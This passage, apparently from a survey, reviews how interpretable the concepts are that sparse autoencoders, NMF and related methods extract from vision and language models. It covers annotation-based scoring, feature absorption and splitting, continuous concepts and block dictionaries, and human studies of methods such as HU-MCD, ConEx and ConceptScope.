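### Testing features against annotations

Researchers can run user studies on 20 concepts, but not on every feature of a large SAE. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead used labels that people had already given to images. Their datasets contained images of birds, annotated for 312 attributes such as bill colour, and of everyday scenes, annotated for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

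For each attribute, the researchers looked for the feature whose active images best matched the annotated ones, by F1 score. Suppose 80 images have the attribute, and a feature is active in 100 images, including 60 of those 80. The feature's precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. To correct for chance matches, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

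They also allowed up to three features to represent an attribute together. The algorithm picks the best feature, removes the images it accounts for, and looks for another feature that matches the rest. This consistently gave better matches than using one feature. Their example is a "striped belly" attribute split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. But the algorithm counts the attribute as present when any of the features is active, so this pair would also accept striped wings and plain bellies. The algorithm is better suited to an attribute that takes several forms, each with its own feature.

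A feature can match an attribute just because the two tend to appear together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to create pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of 2. After automatic filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs showing a scene with and without an object. In a blind check of the filtered bird pairs, the researchers still rejected about one in ten because of imperfect edits.

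Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. With a TopK SAE trained on birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when several features could represent an object, and negatively correlated when only one could. Klotz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized dictionaries are the best compromise. All the SAEs matched the annotations much less well than linear classifiers trained on the activations and labels.

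This test can cover far more features than a user study, but it only measures agreement with categories that someone chose to label. A feature for the shadow under a branch would get no credit without a matching label, even if everyone recognised it at once. A good match also doesn't guarantee that a person could work out the attribute from the feature's top images, because no participants saw them.

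### Do automatic scores agree with people?

Automatic scores for feature labels usually measure how well a label predicts where its feature will be active. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs whose atoms had stayed close to their random starting values, and these scored almost as well on this measure as normal SAEs.

Scores that don't use labels can fail in a similar way. Klotz and colleagues tested one that measures how alike a feature's most activating images are. It gave about the same values for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Another, which measures how well the features preserve the activations' nearest neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Their own two scores were clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations than for the trained SAEs.

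There is less evidence on whether automatic scores match human judgement. Shafran and colleagues found good agreement between GPT-4o-mini and people, but on only 50 examples. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate GPT-4o's summaries of ECO-Concept's concepts. Average ratings on the seven datasets ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 out of 5, which suggests that the summaries were usually acceptable. But people saw each summary next to three of the concept's top examples, similar to the ones GPT-4o had used to write it, and they had no incorrect summaries for comparison. ECO-Concept also trains its concepts to be easy for a language model to summarise, so summaries of ordinary NMF concepts might be rated lower.

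The same study reports both how many concepts the language model rated as meaningful and how often people found the intruder. Averaged over the datasets, the four methods ranked in the same order on both measures. The two measures agreed much less on individual datasets. For film reviews, the language model rated only 35% of COCKATIEL's concepts as meaningful, yet people found the intruder 83% of the time. For hotel reviews, the figures were 60% and 67%.

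Automatic scores may therefore be good enough for comparing whole methods but unreliable for a particular set of concepts. A better check would show people a set of examples for each feature and ask them to choose the label that fits from several, only one of which was written for that feature. Including examples that score in the middle range for the feature would also test whether the label describes more than the highest-scoring examples.

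## Why many extracted features remain hard to interpret

Even with NMF concepts, participants in the matching and intruder tests answered wrongly about 20% to 40% of the time. Some of these errors reflect the difficulty of the tests, but people can't make sense of some features at all. At least six causes contribute, and they need different remedies. For example, a better display can't fix a feature that mixes two concepts, and some features represent concepts that have no word, which a better factorisation wouldn't change.

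### An objective that leaves people out

NMF and SAEs receive only the matrix A. If every row of A were linked to the wrong photograph, the factorisation would return the same concept vectors with the same error, but the example crops would no longer make sense. A low error and a small number of active features therefore can't show that a person will recognise a feature.

The objective can even favour dictionaries that are harder to read. As the earlier example with three atoms showed, a penalty on the sum of the coefficients is smaller when one combined atom replaces two separate ones. If wheels often appear on grass, an SAE can therefore lower its penalty by adding a "wheel on grass" atom, without losing accuracy. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary can grow without limit, an optimal solution can give every activation its own atom, producing an accurate and very sparse dictionary that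 merely lists the data.

The same penalty splits quantities that are rarely absent into two features. Dorrell discusses pairs of SAE features in a language model that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and whose atoms point in opposite directions. He proves that, in the one-dimensional case, a quantity gets one feature if it is at its minimum more than half of the time and two opposite features otherwise. If brightness were split this way, one feature would be active on bright images and the other on dark ones. Someone who inspected the two features separately would look for two concepts, although the network has only one.

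Both effects are fairly easy to detect. Opposite pairs have a cosine similarity close to −1. Excessive refinement shows up when enlarging the dictionary keeps lowering the error while the top examples of each new feature come from fewer and fewer images or documents.

Training can still produce features that people recognise, even when the objective doesn't refer to human concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest that people and networks both benefit from describing many situations with a few reusable parts, and that this leads them to similar concepts. They compared SAEs with 131,072 features trained on two text-embedding models. About 11,000 features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other whose coefficients correlated at 0.7 or more across texts, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These were only 8% of the features, rising to about 21% with a threshold of 0.5.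 Both models also learned from human writing, which could explain the overlap without any general pressure towards human concepts. Recognisable features are common enough to make the methods useful, but the objective doesn't guarantee that any particular feature will be recognisable.

### Mixed, split and absorbed concepts

In Peng and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for these. When a dictionary has too few atoms for all the concepts, one atom can combine concepts that tend to occur together. NMF also combines concepts when k is too small, and at a late layer the network may already have merged some concepts. The top examples of such a feature usually fall into several groups, each easy to describe.

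The opposite problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a linear classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split if an additional feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, because both features are easy to recognise and either level of detail can be useful.

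Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose that a layer adds (1, 0) to the activation of every word that starts with S, and another (0, 1) for the word "short". The activation is then (1, 0) for "sun" and (1, 1) for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Atoms | Coefficients of "sun" | Coefficients of "short" | Sum for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
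| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser, so training favours it. Its first atom still looks like a "starts with S" feature, but it is inactive for "short" because the other atom has absorbed the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic activations built from four features, each a direction in 50 dimensions perpendicular to the others. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When a narrower feature could occur only together with a broader one, the SAE's atom for the broader feature stopped activating whenever the narrower feature was present, and its atom for the narrower feature became the sum of both directions. The other two features were unaffected.

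The researchers then examined SAEs while Gemma-2-2B named the first letters of words. One feature at layer 3 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" feature's atom was only about a fifth as similar as the S feature's atom to the direction that a linear classifier used for S. However, the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting its coefficient to zero affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from the atom. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" starts with S, but someone monitoring only the S feature would have missed it.

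Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the expected features are completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates.

Detecting absorption requires looking at the examples a feature misses. The top examples of a feature for words starting with S all fit that description, so people would describe the feature confidently and pass an intruder test even if absorption makes it miss some of these words. To find the misses, one can train a linear classifier for the concept at the same layer and inspect the examples that it recognises but the feature doesn't. If a more specific feature is active on those examples, absorption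 is the likely explanation. The classifier needs labelled examples, so this method doesn't work for a concept nobody has thought of.

Peng and colleagues offer the most serious challenge to the view that absorption is unavoidable. They predict that a broad feature lost to absorption returns once the dictionary is large enough to include it alongside the narrower ones. The table shows how often the feature for an initial "a" was active on inputs with three more specific beginnings.

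| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, most of these inputs instead activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest SAE had both the broad feature and the specific ones. But it also allowed 128 active features per input, compared with 32 in the two smaller SAEs, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128. The number of active features per input may therefore matter more than the size of the dictionary.

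This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Dorrell's objective penalises the sum of the coefficients, whereas Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features and assume that the strengths of the broad and narrow concepts vary freely. If "short" produced (1, 1) in one text and (1, 3) in another, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) could no longer reconstruct both, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) could. Allowing more active features is therefore a reasonable first response to absorption. However, Chanin and colleagues found that tuning size and sparsity reduced absorption but did not eliminate it, and Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, not the internal layers of a model that generates text.

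### Concepts that vary continuously

Temperature, colour and the direction a curve faces have no natural divisions. Suppose a network represents a curve's direction θ with two channels, as (cos θ, sin θ), so that all directions form a circle. Four atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reconstruct every point on the circle, but most points need two of them. A curve at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 times the first atom plus 0.5 times the second. If only one atom may be active at a time, the dictionary needs many more atoms. With 12 atoms spaced 30 degrees apart, no curve is more than 15 degrees from the nearest atom, and the squared error is at most 7% of the activation's squared length.

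Each of the 12 features then covers one slice of the circle. Someone who inspects only one of them will find curves facing a particular way and may conclude that the network has a dedicated detector for them. That description fits the examples but misses orientation, the continuous quantity that connects this feature to the other 11.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. (A manifold is a curved line or surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) They found curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, days and colours in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Gradually moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's next-word probabilities smoothly.

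To test how SAEs handle such shapes, the researchers built synthetic activations from known shapes in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 atoms on them. A compact group of atoms covered each shape best when about four atoms were active per activation. Unrelated shapes shared atoms when fewer were active, while having more active made many of them redundant and each one less specific, which they call dilution. They conclude that SAEs on real models represent a concept through a mix of atoms that cover its shape as a group and atoms that each cover a local slice, so a single feature can suggest a meaning that the whole concept doesn't have.

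One remedy, proposed in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), is to replace each atom with a block, a small group of directions that become active together. In the example, one block of two directions represents the curve at 30 degrees by the coordinates (0.87, 0.5). The length of this vector, 1, gives the strength of the concept, and its angle gives the curve's direction. Two of the three variants keep only the few blocks with the longest vectors, much as a TopK SAE keeps the largest coefficients. The coordinates inside a block can take any value, including negative ones.

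The researchers tested these dictionaries in several ways:

- On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution. A TopK SAE explained about 53%. The data matched the assumptions behind blocks, so this shows that the method works when they hold.
- In the classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE features had each covered a limited range of curve directions. A single block was active for all of them.
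- In the vision model DINOv3, the average block used about three dimensions, even when it could have used 16.

Describing DINOv3's activations at a fixed accuracy took fewer bits with blocks of directions than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions did best. Part of this advantage arises because specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 three-direction blocks takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 single directions takes about 239. But grouping unrelated directions would leave more of the activation unexplained, and describing the remainder would use up some of the savings. The result supports the idea that many visual concepts have a few dimensions, though it doesn't show that people find blocks easier to understand.

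A block is harder to display than a single feature. One DINOv3 block ran from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and its ten strongest examples might show only one end of that range. Fel and colleagues therefore colour each image patch by its position within the block. When they used an image generator to produce images from different positions in its blocks, neighbouring images resembled each other, but the axes of the resulting grid had no clear meaning, so the method can gather a concept into one block without explaining how the concept varies. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language and video poorly, and suggest that hierarchical or temporal structure calls for other units.

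Peng and colleagues question whether curved arrangements require a new unit. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, for children, adults and old people, each of which fades in and out gradually with age. The activations then follow a curved path from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), although every feature is an ordinary direction. Peng and colleagues found that small sets of SAE features could reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. A curve in a plot alone therefore does not refute the idea that concepts are directions.

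On either account, it helps to look at related features together. Several features probably represent one continuous concept if their examples shift gradually, such as from cold to mild to hot, and only neighbouring features are active at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues warn that looking for similar atoms may not be enough to find such groups, so they instead use statistics on which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other.

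### Regularities without a name

A factorisation can also return patterns that have no name. For example, Fel and colleagues split the response of InceptionV1's curve block into components that repeat at different intervals as a curve rotates. A component that repeats every 360 degrees explained 59% of the variance, one that repeats every 180 degrees 18%, and one that repeats every 120 degrees 12%.

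One component responds to a curve and to copies of it turned by 120 and 240 degrees, and no everyday word describes what these curves have in common. If this component were a separate feature, its top examples would be curves facing three different ways, and it would look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. The pattern became clear only because the researchers showed the network synthetic curves at every angle and plotted the response.

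Choosing labels from a fixed list can hide the fact that a feature is hard to interpret. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used NetDissect, which gives a neuron the best-matching label from an annotated set of images. They labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using a different set of images each time, and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. It may respond to something that neither word describes, such as a shape or a texture, or it may respond to a mix of concepts.

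In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues question whether named concepts are natural building blocks for a network. They trained linear classifiers on features from an image classifier to recognise labelled objects and parts, and compared their performance with the scene classifier's. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each category is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to recognise than "bathroom", which makes it less plausible that the network identifies a bathroom by first detecting these objects. However, the comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features.

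To test whether a feature is coherent but lacks a name, one can ask people to sort new examples into those that activate it and those that don't, and then to describe it. If they sort the examples reliably but describe the feature in different words, it is probably coherent and they lack a word for it. If they can't sort the examples either, there is no reason yet to think that a missing word is the problem. Without this test, one could explain away any incoherent feature as a pattern that human language can't describe.

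People can still understand a feature that has no one-word name. For the component that repeats every 180 degrees, a short phrase is enough, such as "the curve's orientation, whichever way up it is". Specialists routinely invent terms for patterns that others would need a sentence to describe. A feature is hard to interpret when even a long description doesn't let people predict when it will be active.

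### Grass, green or outdoor light

Suppose that the ten top crops for a feature all show a sunlit lawn. The feature might respond to the texture of grass, to the colour green or to outdoor light, and all three explanations fit every example. Showing ten more sunlit lawns wouldn't help. What would help is a set of images in which the three properties come apart:

| Test image | Grass | Green | Outdoor light |
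|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit lawn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green carpet indoors | No | Yes | No |
| Dry yellow grass in the sun | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pot of green grass under a lamp | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beach at noon | No | No | Yes |

If the coefficients for these images were 10, 9, 1, 9 and 0, the feature would respond mainly to green. Coefficients of 10, 0, 9, 9 and 0 would suggest that it responds to grass. With coefficients of 10, 0, 4, 4 and 0, the feature would respond only to grass, but much more strongly when the grass is both green and sunlit, so none of the three words alone would describe it.

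The original crops might have been ambiguous for two reasons. First, the image collection may contain yellow grass and green carpets that don't appear among the top ten crops. Showing crops with middling or zero coefficients would solve this problem. Second, all the grass in the collection may be equally green and sunlit. Like the blade and jeans that always appeared in equal parts, the three properties would then share a single NMF vector, even if the network represents them along three different directions. Changing which crops are displayed can't correct this, so the researcher needs more varied images.

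Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that concept vectors depend heavily on the choice of images, even when people supply the labels. They used Kim and colleagues' method to find vectors for the same 32 labelled concepts in two sets of images. The classifiers used to find the vectors recognised their concepts well in both sets, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. For "rock", it was slightly negative, perhaps because rocks appear alongside different things in the two sets. Noise in training the classifiers could also have lowered the similarity.

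Cutting out a segment creates another ambiguity. A dark, curved piece enlarged to a full image could belong to a tyre, a frying pan or a shoe. Outlining the segment on the original photograph shows its size and surroundings, but the viewer may then simply name the object.

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive program that extracts concepts with ACE and shows five image patches for each, with more on request. Ten people who were not experts in deep learning used it to study the classifier GoogLeNet. One participant described a group of concepts shared by tigers and tiger cats as "green areas". This description fits the patches, but the classifier could be relying on the colour, on vegetation or on a typical outdoor background. Four of the ten also found it hard to connect a concept with its segments in a photograph, even though the program could outline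 them.

The most reliable way to resolve the ambiguity is to change one property at a time. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues rendered 12 objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, and moved only the sun. The strength of one DINOv3 block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the strength of another followed the amount of shadow. Both blocks were active for all 12 objects. In ordinary photographs, the first block might have seemed to represent whichever objects were brightly lit.

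Someone who only wants to explain predictions on familiar photographs may not need this precision. If grass in these photographs is always green and sunlit, "grass" and "green" lead to the same expectations. The difference matters when the classifier is given photographs taken in a dry summer, indoors or in another country.

### Too many concepts at once

Even if every feature were clear, there might be too many to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Most participants saw an image with a list of 8, 16 or 32 labelled concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. Their answers determined scores for four possible scenes, and they then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

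| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People with longer lists spent more time on each image but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more of the concepts that were present. Recognition varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 percentage points. If those deviations describe differences between participants, and each group had about 31 people, the drop in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is probably real, but the smaller changes in between could be due to chance.

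People missed more when the list of concepts was longer, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. For the groups with concepts, the researchers counted the scene that scored highest on a participant's answers as that participant's prediction. Longer lists brought no benefit, and concepts had only a small advantage over simple example images.

When participants could trade simplicity for an explanation that matched more of the classifier's predictions, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32. This guideline is useful but rests on preferences, since they didn't test recognition with more than 32 concepts. Few of the participants knew much about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

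These concepts were also labelled objects, such as beds and lamps, so people knew what to look for. Unnamed features would probably be harder to follow. CRAFT's 25 concepts per class are within the suggested limit of 32, but many SAEs use more features than that for a single token or image patch, and their dictionaries contain thousands.

A long list of concepts need not overwhelm people if they don't have to read all of it. Ramaswamy and colleagues required people to judge every concept, but a display can show the five that contribute most to the prediction and hide the rest until someone asks. This works well when a few concepts account for most of the score. When dozens contribute similar amounts, a short list hides much of the explanation, and the viewer needs to know how much is missing. In practice, people are overloaded when they recognise each feature on its own but miss it in the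 full explanation.

### Telling the failures apart

In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang and colleagues report that participants understood most concepts at a glance but got stuck on some that had no uniform pattern. Trying to interpret these seemed hopeless and slowed the analysis. The researchers attribute this partly to automatic extraction, which inevitably produces some noise. They don't report how many concepts were incomprehensible, and the first task explicitly asked participants to look for such concepts.

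Poor displays probably make some features seem harder to interpret than they are. A few top patches can hide a coherent but broader concept, and a single SAE feature can look arbitrary when it is one slice of a continuous quantity. In both cases, the information is available but the viewer hasn't seen it. But a better display doesn't always help, as the fox experiment showed, and it can't make a feature for initial S fire on "short" if the feature misses that word. One could test how much of the problem lies in the display by giving two groups the same random sample of features, showing one group only the top patches and the other a fuller display, and asking both to sort new examples.

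For an individual feature, the result of each change suggests where the problem lies:

| Observation | Likely source of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| People can sort new examples once they have seen middling and inactive ones in full photographs | Display |
| People can sort new examples but can't agree on a name | Human vocabulary |
| People can sort examples only after a larger dictionary separates the feature or a block reunites it with others | Extraction method |
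| The feature separates only after the researcher adds more varied images | Choice of images |

If none of these changes helps, the network itself may not have learned a clear concept. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study examined one class that GoogLeNet recognised well and one on which its accuracy was only about 10 to 30%. The low-accuracy classes included "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. Huang and colleagues describe many of its concepts as random or incomprehensible patches, and two participants noticed that some images labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. In such a case, confusing concepts may accurately describe the classifier, and changing the extraction method until they looked tidy would hide a real fault.

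## Making concepts easier to recognise, and what is lost

Splitting a concept at an earlier layer or grouping directions into blocks changes the factorisation but adds no information about what people recognise. Other methods take that information from outside the network. Grobrügge and colleagues add it before extraction, by cutting images along boundaries that people would draw. *ConEx* replaces the factorisation with a list of words and looks for regions that match them. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) extracts features first, then uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to name them.

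### Cutting along object boundaries

Grobrügge and colleagues call their method HU-MCD, for Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery. It keeps MCD's idea that a concept is a subspace but changes how the images are cut up:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on outlines that people annotated, cuts 400 photographs of a class into segments. HU-MCD uses the finest division available and drops segments that cover less than 1% of the image.
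2. The classifier processes each segment with layer masking, so there is no need to fill the surroundings with a colour.
3. Sparse subspace clustering puts segments in the same group if their activations lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. A faint wheel and a strong wheel can therefore share a group. The number of groups equals the average number of segments per image.
4. PCA finds the main directions within each group, and these span the concept's subspace.
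5. The class score is then divided among the concepts and a remainder, as in MCD.

In the human study, 41 people each answered 15 matching questions, five for each of three methods. The questions were like those in ICE's study. Participants also marked which of the five concepts offered they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
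| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description no other concept in the question shared | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD led to significantly more correct matches than either of the other methods (p < 0.001 for both). Recognition alone is a poor test, since people recognised half of MCD's concepts but could rarely tell them apart because the concepts of one class looked so similar.

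The study doesn't show which change made the difference. HU-MCD differs from MCD in its segments, masking and number of concepts, and it also showed participants cleanly outlined objects instead of blocky regions. Showing MCD's concepts on SAM's segments would have separated the effect of the display from that of the concepts. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% and let participants choose up to three answers, so the success rate from guessing is uncertain.

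To test fidelity, Grobrügge and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 new photographs, hiding and restoring segments instead of changing coefficients. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD on deletion. On insertion, it did better than MCD or about equally well, while ACE was close to a random order. They published these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They also left out segments that mostly matched the remainder, assuming these carried little meaning. In the paper's illustration of the method, completeness is 0.66, which leaves about a third to the remainder.

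An outside comparison is less favourable to HU-MCD. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compares HU-MCD, MCD, ICE and an SAE with five concepts for each of 101 classes. On the classifier InceptionV3, the SAE ranked first for faithfulness and MCD second, so HU-MCD was apparently no more faithful than MCD, the method it extends.

### Starting from words

ConEx first has GPT-4o list visual attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears", "wavy fur" and "friendly expression" for "golden retriever". GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches photographs of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the photographs. It also requires the concepts to cover at least 20% of the object that the class is named after.

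The concept vector is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation of 100 segments with the concept) − (mean activation of 100 segments of other concepts)

If the wheel is at (2, 1, 0) and the only other concept, grass, is at (0, 1, 3), the vector for "wheel" is (2, 0, −3). The middle channel is zero because both concepts have the same value there. If half of the other segments show the fence, (1, 1, 0), the vector becomes (1.5, 0, −1.5). A "wheel" vector therefore depends on the other concepts it is compared with. It is good at telling wheels from those concepts, but ConEx does not rebuild activations from such vectors, so there is no reconstruction error to reveal a missing concept.

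The user study had 58 participants and followed nearly the same design as HU-MCD's, again with three methods and 15 questions per person:

| Measure | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

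ConEx did best on all four measures, but the comparison did not include HU-MCD. HU-MCD scored 70.2% and ConEx 72.1% in separate studies with different people and photographs. ACE's score went from 43% to 58% between those studies, so the two-point gap between HU-MCD and ConEx is not evidence that either is better.

The published p-values are also hard to reconcile with the scores. For recognisable concepts, the 13-point difference between ACE and MCD has a p-value of 0.35, whereas the 8-point difference between ConEx and MCD has a p-value of 0.001. All twelve pairwise p-values match those in the HU-MCD study exactly or very closely, although the scores differ. The table may contain an error, so it is safer to disregard the p-values until someone can check them against the individual answers.

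Participants also rated sets of ConEx concepts from ten classes on a 10-point scale, giving 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. They did not rate concepts from other methods for comparison. A useful explanation can also score low on correspondence. "Ski pants" would get a low score for "shovel", yet it was the useful finding about the photograph of the astronaut.

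ConEx scored better on fidelity than ACE, ICE and MCD. When concepts were restored in a ResNet50's input, ConEx's area under the curve was 51.2, compared with 48.2 for MCD, the next best. When concepts were hidden, a lower area was better, and ConEx's was 8.7 compared with 9.6. ConEx measures a concept's importance by setting its pixels to zero, which brings back the problem of fill colours. The researchers report that using other fills, such as noise and blur, changed the differences between methods by less than 2%.

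### Naming and filtering afterwards

Choi and Lim trained an SAE with 32,768 features on activations from the vision-language model CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. They dropped features that were active in too many images. They also dropped those whose activation never exceeded 0.5, because these rarely showed a clear concept. That left 3,103 features, or 9% of the dictionary. GPT-4o then named each one in two or three words, based on the five images that activated it most strongly, with everything outside the active region darkened. Naming them all cost about $7.

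The names are only for human readers. To sort the features, ConceptScope hides a feature's region of the image, or everything outside it, and measures how well CLIP still matches the image to the class name. Features that matter for the match are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context". A context concept that is unusually strong in a class counts as a "bias". For example, about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

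This describes how CLIP represents the photographs and doesn't show what another classifier relies on. Choi and Lim partly addressed this by sorting test images according to their target and bias concepts. All 34 classifiers they tested tended to be most accurate when both concepts were strong and least accurate when both were weak. A good hypothesis is therefore that a turtle classifier relies on beaches, which one can test by changing the background.

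CLIP also has biases. When Choi and Lim pasted the same albatrosses onto an ocean and onto a forest, the images' average similarity to the word "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean and 0.252 with the forest. They argue that their sorting is robust because it uses relative changes in similarity.

Choi and Lim had a second model name the features, but no people tested the names. The two models' names had an average similarity of 0.86 in one text-embedding space. However, "textured" and "knitted fringe" had a similarity of 0.81, and the paper gives no value for unrelated names. Both models also received the same five images, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake that comes from those images.

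*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) names each feature by giving GPT-5.5 the 25 images that activate it most strongly, instead of five. This makes it easier to notice an image that doesn't fit, but still leaves out images that activate the feature more weakly. Qin and colleagues name features without a separate model. Their version of CLIP produces sparse features for both text and images, so they run 98,619 words through it and name each feature after the words that activate it most. This works only for networks that process text and images in the same space, and only for features that some word activates.

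ConceptScope's instructions to GPT-4o assume that the images share a concept. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) also allows the answer "no common characteristic", much as Sun and colleagues did for text. But this option can cause a shared concept to be missed. One worked example in the paper's instructions gives this answer for a feature with four usable descriptions, of a clock beside a banner, lettering on umbrellas, a yellow rectangle and a protest sign. Three of the four mention writing, so the feature may well respond to text.

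Filtering features by their meaning is riskier than leaving some unnamed. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model scores the named features and removes those that are hard to see, don't distinguish the classes or describe shortcuts such as the background. This makes sense for building a new classifier that should avoid shortcuts, but if the goal is to explain an existing classifier, it would remove the evidence that the classifier uses a shortcut.

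### Does HU-MCD find only coarse objects?

Choi and Lim object that HU-MCD finds coarse objects and backgrounds but handles textures, colours and subtypes poorly. For example, they say it typically finds "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while their SAE has separate features for commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and for landing and flying. Grobrügge and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

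The objection is plausible because a texture rarely has an outline. HU-MCD also sets the number of concepts to the average number of segments per image, which leaves few concepts for subtypes. But Choi and Lim offer only examples, which don't compare the methods fairly. Grobrügge and colleagues ran HU-MCD on one class, "airliner", where one wouldn't expect military aircraft, whereas the SAE learned from all of ImageNet. HU-MCD can also process a mixed set of images, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same photographs with the same number of concepts.

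ConceptScope is weaker on textures than on objects. Choi and Lim picked the best feature for each labelled attribute and measured how well it predicted the label. The average F1 score was 0.83 for objects and 0.57 for textures. The better of two captioning models scored only 0.40 on textures, partly because captions often reduced "dotted pattern" to "pattern". Features learned without words seem to preserve textures better than descriptions do, but even a large dictionary captures textures less well than objects.

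### Recognisable concepts and missing ones

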